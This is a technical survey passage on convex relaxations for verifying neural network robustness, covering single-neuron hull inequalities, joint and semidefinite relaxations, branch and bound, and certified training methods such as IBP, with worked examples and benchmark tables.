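ℓ(I ∪ {h}) = ℓ(I) − d_h is negative, so d_h is greater than ℓ(I). Replacing d_h with ℓ(I) can only raise the right-hand side, and the result simplifies to the right-hand side of the inequality. Proving that no other inequalities are needed is harder, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use results on submodular functions to do it.

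For neuron 1 of the example, d₁ = d₂ = 2 and u = 2. With I = {2}, ℓ(I) is 0, and adding input 1 lowers it to −2, so the inequality is y1 ≤ 2t₂ = x2 + 1. Swapping the inputs gives y1 ≤ x1 + 1. For neuron 2, x2 has weight −1, so its low end is x2 = 1, and the inequalities are y2 ≤ 1 − x2 and y2 ≤ x1 + 1.

Adding y1 ≤ x2 + 1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which rules out the triangle LP's false solution, where y1 + y2 = 3. Since y3 ≥ 0, the margin is at least c − 2, and the new LP reaches this value at the input (0, 0) with y1 = y2 = 1 and y3 = 0. The required value of c falls from 5/2 to 2.

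### Finding the right inequality among many

A neuron with n inputs of non-zero weight can have up to ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) of these inequalities. This maximum is two for the neurons above, but about 5 × 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. A verifier can't list that many, but at any given point it only needs the tightest one.

In every inequality, the coefficients of the tᵢ add up to u, and no coefficient exceeds dᵢ. The tightest inequality is the one that minimizes the sum of the tᵢ weighted by these coefficients. We can find it by going through the tᵢ from smallest to largest and giving each the largest coefficient allowed, until the coefficients add up to u. The indices that receive their full dᵢ form I, and the next index, which receives the remainder, is h.

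Sorting takes O(n log n) time, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the minimum can be found in O(n) time, so checking a point takes about as long as computing the neuron's pre-activation. This check is called separation because, if the point lies outside the hull, the inequality it finds separates the point from the hull. The whole relaxation can therefore be solved in polynomial time, despite its exponential number of inequalities.

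The triangle's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), divides the same u units among the inputs in proportion to the dᵢ, so it uses the weighted average of the tᵢ, while the hull's bound uses the lowest tᵢ first. The two bounds agree when all the tᵢ are equal. They differ most when some inputs are near their high ends and others near their low ends. For example, suppose a neuron has no bias and an even number n of inputs in [−1, 1], all with weight 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the triangle allows y to be as large as n/2, while the hull allows only the correct value, 0.

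This comparison assumes that l and u come from the same input intervals. If a verifier has proved a narrower interval for z by other means, the triangle's upper line may be tighter at some points, so both bounds are worth keeping.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result. To bound each neuron, one of them, OptC2V, solves the triangle LP, finds the most violated inequality at each preceding neuron, adds these inequalities and solves again. It does this for three rounds.

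FastC2V avoids the LP solver and keeps one upper line per neuron. It makes a backward pass with DeepPoly's lines, then runs the minimising input forward along the lines used in that pass. Wherever the resulting point violates an inequality from Theorem 1, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line. Another backward pass then gives a new bound, and the verifier keeps the better of the two.

In the example, DeepPoly's first bound is c − 3, reached at x1 = 1 with any x2. If the pass returns (1, 0), the forward run gives y1 = y2 = 3/2, which violates both y1 ≤ x2 + 1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2. With these two constraints as the new upper lines, the second bound is c − 2, which is tighter than the triangle LP's bound even though the method uses only one upper and one lower line per neuron.

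The best lower slope for neuron 3 has also changed, from 1 with the triangle's upper line to 0 with the new upper lines. This is because the bound with lower slope α is now c − 2 − 3α/2, which is highest at α = 0. A verifier that changes its upper lines should therefore optimise the lower slopes again.

### How many more images the new inequalities verify

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested these methods on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out misclassified images. The table gives the number of images each method verified against ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column is the number of images for which gradient attacks found no adversarial example. The kPoly figures come from the kPoly paper.

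| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
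| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

On the 6×100 network, DeepPoly verifies 160 images. Solving the triangle LP adds only 41, while the inequalities from Theorem 1 let OptC2V verify another 228. The triangle therefore limited verification on this network much more than the slopes or intervals did. For 413 images, OptC2V cannot verify robustness and the attacks find no adversarial example.

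The average times per image, in seconds, show what the improvement costs:

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.7 | 50.5 | 8.7 | 136.7 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 5.6 | 2,824.7 | 57.2 | 3,450.7 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 7.4 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 102.0 |

FastC2V verifies more images than the LP on six of the seven networks, and on 6×100 it takes about a sixth of the time. On 9×200, FastC2V takes one minute per image, compared with 47 for the LP. OptC2V takes longer than the LP on every network, but only 22% longer on 9×200, because solving the first LPs is most of the work.

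ConvBig is the exception: the LP verifies 743 images and FastC2V verifies 691. The LP adds 91 images to DeepPoly's count, and Theorem 1 adds only 28 to the LP's. FastC2V changes the upper lines but keeps DeepPoly's lower ones, so it can't correct a poor lower slope, whereas the LP keeps both lower sides of every triangle. Slopes and the intervals that depend on them probably caused more of the loss on this network. ConvBig is the only one of the seven networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains networks to be certifiable.

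A user can run the same comparison on a sample of images. If the triangle LP verifies many more than DeepPoly, optimising the slopes is the natural next step. If it verifies few more and many images remain undecided, better slopes won't help much, and the verifier needs a tighter relaxation.

### What the convex relaxation barrier limits

OptC2V and FastC2V relax one neuron at a time, yet they exceed the limit that Salman and colleagues named the convex relaxation barrier. They can do this because the theorem covers relaxations that use only a neuron's pre-activation z and output y, while the new inequalities also use the neuron's inputs.

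The barrier limits relaxations in z alone, but the example and the experiments show that it does not limit all single-neuron methods. It is nevertheless often described as if it did. Shmuel and Katz, for example, write that it inherently limits the precision of single-neuron relaxation. Proposition B.3 of Salman and colleagues supports the narrower reading, since it shows that grouping neurons gains nothing if the verifier has only an interval for each pre-activation. The barrier therefore depends on the information a constraint uses, whether the constraint covers one neuron or many.

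The hull over a neuron's inputs is the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron when we know only a separate interval for each input. This limits it in deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons and the intervals ignore the relations between them. Even in the first layer, the example still requires 2 instead of 3/2.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

The remaining false solution is at (0, 0), where the LP allows y1 = y2 = 1. Here y1 = 1 is the average of neuron 1's outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and y2 = 1 is the average of neuron 2's outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No single mixture of inputs produces both averages, but each is valid for its own neuron, so only a constraint that involves both outputs can exclude this point.

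k-ReLU, which Singh and others published in 2019 and implemented in kPoly, recovers this lost relation by relaxing k neurons together. With k = 2, bounds on the sum and difference of the example's first two pre-activations confine (z1, z2) to the diamond of pairs that really occur. The joint hull over that diamond gives the inequality found earlier,

y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

Combining this with y3 ≥ x1 − 1/2 gives a margin of at least c − 3/2, which is exact.

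The difficulty is the number of possible groups. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and larger groups also have more constraints each. In Shmuel and Katz's scheme, one family of joint bounds has 4 members for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore select only two or three neurons to treat jointly in each round.

They illustrate the benefit with a small network that has a layer of absolute-value neurons followed by two ReLUs. DeepPoly and the single-neuron LP both give a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, so neither can prove that the output is positive. At the LP's solution, the two ReLUs have pre-activations of 5 and 7, and the first ReLU's upper line allows an output of 5.25 instead of 5. Eight joint bounds on the two ReLUs remove this error of 0.25 and raise the lower bound to 0.1, which proves that the output is positive.

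Jointly relaxing more groups of neurons can reduce the number of queries a verifier solves within a time limit. With a limit of 235 minutes for each of 344 queries, Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly's bounds, 301 with joint bounds for a few selected neurons, and 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. Most of these queries involved leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope when off, so the counts don't directly measure how loose the triangle relaxation is for ordinary ReLUs.

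### Constraining products of neuron values

Semidefinite relaxations use products of values to recover relations between them. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) starts from an exact description of the ReLU: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The equation forces y to equal either 0 or z. The relaxation replaces each product of two values with a new variable, such as ⟨y²⟩ or ⟨yz⟩, and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite. The square of any linear expression, written with these variables, is then at least the square of the expression's value.

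In the example, the product constraint for neuron 1 becomes ⟨y1²⟩ = ⟨y1z1⟩. Expanding the square then gives ⟨(2y1 − z1)²⟩ = ⟨z1²⟩, and the matrix condition implies

y1 ≤ (z1 + √⟨z1²⟩)/2.

The same holds for neuron 2. The products also preserve the relation between the neurons, because ⟨z1²⟩ + ⟨z2²⟩ = 2⟨x1²⟩ + 2⟨x2²⟩, which is at most 4 over the input box. The two square roots therefore add up to at most 2√2, so y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + √2. The required constant is 1/2 + √2, or about 1.91. The remaining error arises because the relaxation allows x2 = 0 and ⟨x2²⟩ = 1 together, as if x2 were 1 half the time and −1 the other half.

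Modern semidefinite methods also include the triangle's upper line, but they are slow. Boyer and colleagues report average times of 559 to 6,717 seconds per image for four semidefinite methods on an MNIST network named 9×100.

Chiu and colleagues avoid most of this cost by using semidefinite constraints to derive linear bounds for an ordinary backward pass. Their results for ℓ2 perturbations compare directly with α-CROWN, whose lines cannot beat the triangle relaxation. The figures are percentages of the test images:

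| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN, normal training | 0.15 | 3 | 69 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN, normal training | 8/255 | 5 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 39.5 | 63.5 |

On the first network, the average time rose from 2.3 to 10.1 seconds per image. Neither method split cases in these runs. Gains this large are unlikely for ℓ∞ perturbations, whose input set is already a box.

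### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound recovers a neuron's on/off state by splitting the problem into cases, and it can split a case again if the bound there is still negative.

Splitting neuron 1 of the example doesn't help. In the on case, y1 = z1, but the input (1, 1) is still feasible for the LP, and the second triangle allows y2 = 1 there. Neuron 2's interval also stays at [−2, 2], because z1 = 0 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Splitting neurons 1 and 2 gives four cases, and the hardest requires exactly 3/2.

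Neuron 3 needs no split here. Its output has a positive coefficient in the margin, so the minimisation already pushes y3 down to max(0, z3). *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses this observation to reduce the number of binary variables in an exact MILP. It writes the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2, where minimising a positive multiple of |z| requires only a linear program. In the last hidden layer, only neurons with negative coefficients then need a binary variable, about half the layer if the signs are balanced. The same saving applies when bounding a hidden neuron, because the layer before it then acts as the last hidden layer.

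Splitting neuron 3 lowers the required constant to 15/7, even though the LP's solution had no error there, because the split narrows the intervals of neurons 1 and 2. Splitting neuron 1, where the solution did have an error, gained nothing. The scores of Liao and colleagues don't account for the benefit of splitting neuron 3 because they assume that the intervals stay fixed.

Tighter relaxations also reduce the number of cases. Suppose we add the inequalities from Theorem 1 and split only neuron 1. In the on case, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2, so y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1. In the off case, y1 = 0 and y2 ≤ x1 + 1, so the same bound holds. Both cases then require at most 3/2, so two cases are enough, whereas the triangle relaxation needed four.

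The number of cases can double with each split, so extra time often achieves little on hard networks. On the 5×100 network, α,β-CROWN verified 33% of the images with a 10-second limit, 35% with 30 seconds and 40% with 2,000 seconds.

The small MILPs of Liao and colleagues use the scores to choose which ReLUs to treat exactly. For one image on 5×100, they measured the average width of the third layer's intervals:

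| Exact ReLUs | Average interval width | Time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (triangle LP) | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 24.5 |
| 23 | 1.09 | 70.0 |

Encoding fifteen ReLUs exactly makes the intervals 29% narrower than the triangle LP does, but takes about nine times as long. Choosing the neurons well can reduce how many need exact encoding. On a CIFAR-10 network, four ReLUs chosen by score gave about the same accuracy as 24 chosen by an older rule that multiplies a neuron's weight by its interval width.

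The LP's solution can therefore guide the choice of method as well as the choice of neurons. If only a few neurons have large scores, treating them exactly is likely to be practical. If the error is spread over hundreds of neurons, treating each one exactly removes only a small part of it, so a tighter relaxation of every neuron is the better first step.

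## Training the network so that the relaxation is tight

All the methods so far take the network's weights as given. Someone who controls the training can instead choose weights for which an easily computed bound is tight enough. This approach, called certified training, puts a verifier's lower bound on the margin into the training loss.

The example network shows how much the weights matter. Multiply the weight of x2 in the first two neurons by a factor t between 0 and 1, so that z1 = x1 + t·x2 and z2 = x1 − t·x2. The required constants become:

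| Method | Formula | t = 1 | t = 1/2 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Triangle LP | 3/2 + t | 5/2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong–Kolter | 15/8 + t | 23/8 | 19/8 | 15/8 |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 + 2t | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The true worst case does not depend on t, but all the relaxed bounds improve as t falls. At t = 0 the triangle LP is exact, even though all three neurons are still unstable. However, the network then ignores x2, which may be necessary for classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

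### Wong and Kolter's training loss

If m₁, m₂, … are the margins against the rival classes, the cross-entropy loss used in normal training is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which falls when any margin rises. Wong and Kolter replace each margin with the lower bound from their backward pass. The new loss is therefore at least as high as the true loss anywhere in the box. For the original example with c = 2, the bound is −7/8 and the loss is 1.22, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Gradient descent can minimise the new loss because the whole calculation is differentiable, including the intervals.

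Training can shrink an unstable neuron's coefficient or narrow its interval, as happens when t falls. Either change reduces how much the neuron's vertical error lowers the bound. Training can also shift the interval until the neuron becomes stable. Adding a bias b to the first neuron in the original example gives the interval [b − 2, b + 2] and a largest error of 1 − b²/4, which is zero at b = ±2.

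A smaller error therefore lowers the loss, whether or not the neuron becomes stable. Xiao and others penalised the number of unstable neurons directly, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The penalty was meant to leave a MILP solver with fewer on/off choices after training.

Wong and Kolter tested their loss on a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1. With normal training, PGD raised the error to 81.68%, and their verifier certified no images. With the new loss, the verifier proved that no attack could raise the error above 5.82%, and PGD raised it to 4.11%. The error on unperturbed images rose from 1.07% to 1.80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, it rose from 9.36% to 21.73%. Training the MNIST network took about five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much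 computation as normal training.

### Interval arithmetic as a training method

Gowal and colleagues obtained some of the best certified networks of the time by training with interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), even though it is looser than the triangle LP on every network. This suggests that the convex relaxation barrier does not determine which networks we can certify.

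Gowal and colleagues use a loss that is κ times the ordinary cross-entropy plus (1 − κ) times the cross-entropy computed from the interval bounds. They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is normal training, then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. They found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

The table compares IBP with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. All figures are percentages of test images. For the verified errors, Gowal and colleagues ran a MILP solver for up to ten minutes per image and used an LP instead if it did not finish. The figures in the last column come from interval arithmetic alone.

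| Data and ε | Test error, normal training | Test error, Wong–Kolter | Verified error, Wong–Kolter | Test error, IBP | Verified error, IBP | IBP network, intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 3.01 | 1.06 | 2.23 | 2.92 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65 | 13.52 | 26.92 | 1.66 | 8.05 | 8.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66 | 36.01 | 49.96 | 29.84 | 49.98 | 55.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66 | 71.03 | 79.21 | 50.51 | 67.96 | 68.44 |

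At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, interval arithmetic gives a proven upper bound of 8.21% on the error, and the MILP solver lowers this bound by only 0.16 percentage points. The triangle LP certifies every image that interval arithmetic certifies, so replacing interval arithmetic with the LP would gain very little. This shows that a loose verifier can still certify most robust images if training has adapted the network to it. The result is consistent with the barrier theorem, which compares bounds on a fixed network.

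The result is less favourable at ε = 2/255, where IBP does no better than Wong and Kolter's method and the stronger verifier lowers the IBP network's error by 5.9 points. Gowal and colleagues also cite a published verified error of 46.11% for the Wong–Kolter method, lower than their own 49.98%.

Training for certification also lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. At ε = 8/255, the IBP network misclassifies 50.51% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.66% for a normally trained network.

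### The paradox of certified training

Some of IBP's advantage may come from its speed. On a small MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the Wong–Kolter method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and try more settings. A fairer comparison keeps the architecture the same and changes only the relaxation.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with five relaxations, all looser than the triangle LP, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. One of the five, hBox, gives unstable neurons the same constant bounds as interval arithmetic but treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly.

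The tightness score in the table comes from a normally trained MNIST network. It is the area under the curve of the share of certified images against ε, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation. The other figures are the percentages of images certified after training convolutional networks. They use ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

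| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gives the best result in every column. In two further tests on fully connected networks, IBP gave the best result on MNIST, but CROWN-IBP was slightly better on Fashion-MNIST, with 41.1% against 40.4%.

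Even the worst of these results is far better than the certified accuracy of a network trained only against attacks. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture with PGD at ε = 0.3. The network resisted PGD on 91.0% of the images, but none of the five relaxations could certify more than 11.9%.

A short theorem shows that the best certified share a relaxation can reach is never lower than that of a looser one. This is because the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images with the weights that are best for the looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet it certifies 3.1 points less on MNIST, so gradient descent must have missed better weights for hBox.

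### Discontinuous and sensitive losses

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights. The first is discontinuity. CROWN switches a neuron's lower slope between 0 and 1 when u passes |l|, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump.

The paper's example is a network with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only parameter. When w is between −1 and 1, the neuron's interval is [w − 1, w + 1]. For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses slope 0, which gives the correct lower bound, 1. For w > 0, it uses slope 1, and the bound becomes w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient is positive, so following the gradient to raise the bound increases w. Moving w just below 0 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump.

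hBox has jumps at the points where a neuron becomes always on, because it then replaces constant bounds with the exact relation y = z. IBP and Fast-Lin have no jumps. As a neuron becomes stable, Fast-Lin's two lines both approach the line y = 0 or y = z.

The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound can become when the first layer's weights move along a straight line. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in the distance moved. Fast-Lin and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degrees can multiply from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

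These two properties fit the broad pattern, because IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. But they do not predict how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP does better than DeepZ in all six tests, even though CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive and DeepZ is only sensitive.

A more controlled experiment suggests that discontinuity can harm training. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening each interval by ω at both ends before every ReLU. A second version widened the ends by varying amounts below ω, which made it tighter but introduced jumps. With ω = 2 on MNIST, the continuous version certified 73.4% of the images. The tighter version did better with the fewest jumps, certifying 78.3%, but worse with 100 times as many, certifying 68.0%. With 1,000 times as many, it certified 11.3%, the level of a network that has learned nothing.

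They also tried to fix existing relaxations, for instance by setting CROWN's lower slope to 1. These changes often worsened another property, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If the obstacle is the shape of the loss, another option is to keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over normally distributed random changes to the weights. They prove that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable under a mild growth condition.

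In the one-neuron example, if the random changes to w have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound now rises as w decreases from about 0.17 to 0, so its gradient there points towards the jump. Further away, the jump barely affects the average, and the gradient again points towards larger w. Balauca and colleagues found that too little smoothing leaves the bad local optima in place, while too much flattens the loss.

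They could not compute the average exactly, so they tested two approximations. The first, PGPE, adds random changes to the weights, subtracts the same changes, and compares the two losses. It needs no gradients of the relaxation and can therefore use bounds that are hard to differentiate, such as α-CROWN's. The table gives the percentage of images certified for a small convolutional network:

| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, PGPE |
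|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, DeepPoly does better than ordinary IBP training at the two smaller radii but not at the larger ones. PGPE also starts from a network already trained against PGD, so the last two columns differ in more than smoothing. On an even smaller MNIST network, α-CROWN raised the certified share from DeepPoly's 85.00% to 85.15%, which is weak evidence that tightening the bound further helps.

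PGPE is too slow for larger networks. The second approximation, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights and runs up to 40 times faster. But Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness theorem does not fully cover RGS, because averaging gradients can miss a jump. In the one-neuron example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so no average of these gradients can point towards the jump. RGS may still help by evening out the smaller irregularities caused by sensitivity.

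### Training with one bound and certifying with another

A network can be trained with one bound and verified with another. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), IBP is the preferred method for training, while complete verifiers use tighter bounds inside branch and bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods are based on IBP.

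These methods rarely use IBP alone, because its loose bounds force the network to become too simple. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others published in 2024, trains on a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on adversarial examples. This average is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it doesn't need to be, because the proof comes from the verifier run after training.

Balauca and colleagues compared such methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They certified their own networks with MN-BAB, a complete verifier that combines branch and bound with joint relaxations of several neurons. The results for the largest network, CNN7, come from a benchmark by Mao and others. The last column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under attack.

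| Network (parameters) | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 (281,000) | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 | 45.36 |
| CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 | 55.18 |
| CNN5 | DeepPoly | 65.43 | 53.16 | 54.10 |
| CNN5 | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88 | 54.91 | 56.12 |
| CNN5-L (1.25 million) | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 56.36 | 59.05 |
| CNN5-L | DeepPoly with RGS | 72.64 | 59.34 | 61.23 |
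| CNN7 (17.2 million) | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CNN7 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 63.24 | 64.41 |

DeepPoly certifies 7.8 points more than IBP on CNN5 even without smoothing, and RGS adds only another 1.75. The paradox therefore does not always hold. It may weaken at small radii, where IBP's simplifying effect does more harm than good. A complete verifier can also certify images that DeepPoly's own bounds are too loose to certify.

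DeepPoly with RGS is the best method on both smaller networks, but MTL-IBP on CNN7 has the best result overall. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with DeepPoly because computing the bounds takes too long. IBP's speed is therefore still an advantage, even where a tighter relaxation would train a better network of the same size.

The last two columns show that the verifier's tightness becomes important again. The IBP-trained CNN5 has no gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could not certify more images. Training the same network with MTL-IBP raises standard accuracy by 12 points but leaves a gap of 1.4 points, and the gap on CNN5-L is 2.7 points, even with a complete verifier.

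Standard accuracy remains well above certified accuracy. The best CNN7 classifies 78.8% of unperturbed images correctly, and the verifier certifies 63.2%. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues, which has a different architecture, reached 83.3% standard accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, MTL-IBP reached 36.0% standard and 27.7% certified accuracy at a radius of only 1/255.

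Certified and standard accuracy trade off against each other, so a ranking by one number can hide how the training settings were chosen. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) chooses the settings by multi-objective optimisation. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) extends training for a tight relaxation beyond robustness, adding penalties based on IBP bounds when training networks that stand in for other functions inside optimisation problems.

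### Functions that the triangle LP cannot bound exactly

Even perfect training can't always make the triangle LP exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have a ReLU network on which the LP finds the exact minimum and maximum output for every input box. With a single input, all convex and all monotone piecewise linear functions do. With two inputs, the paper proves that no finite ReLU network has this property even for max(x1, x2). For example, the obvious network is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and over [0, 1] × [0, 1] the LP gives it an upper bound of 3/2 instead of 1.

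The theorem rules out exact bounds but not close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its IBP bounds are within that error of the true range. The result does not show that training can find such a network.
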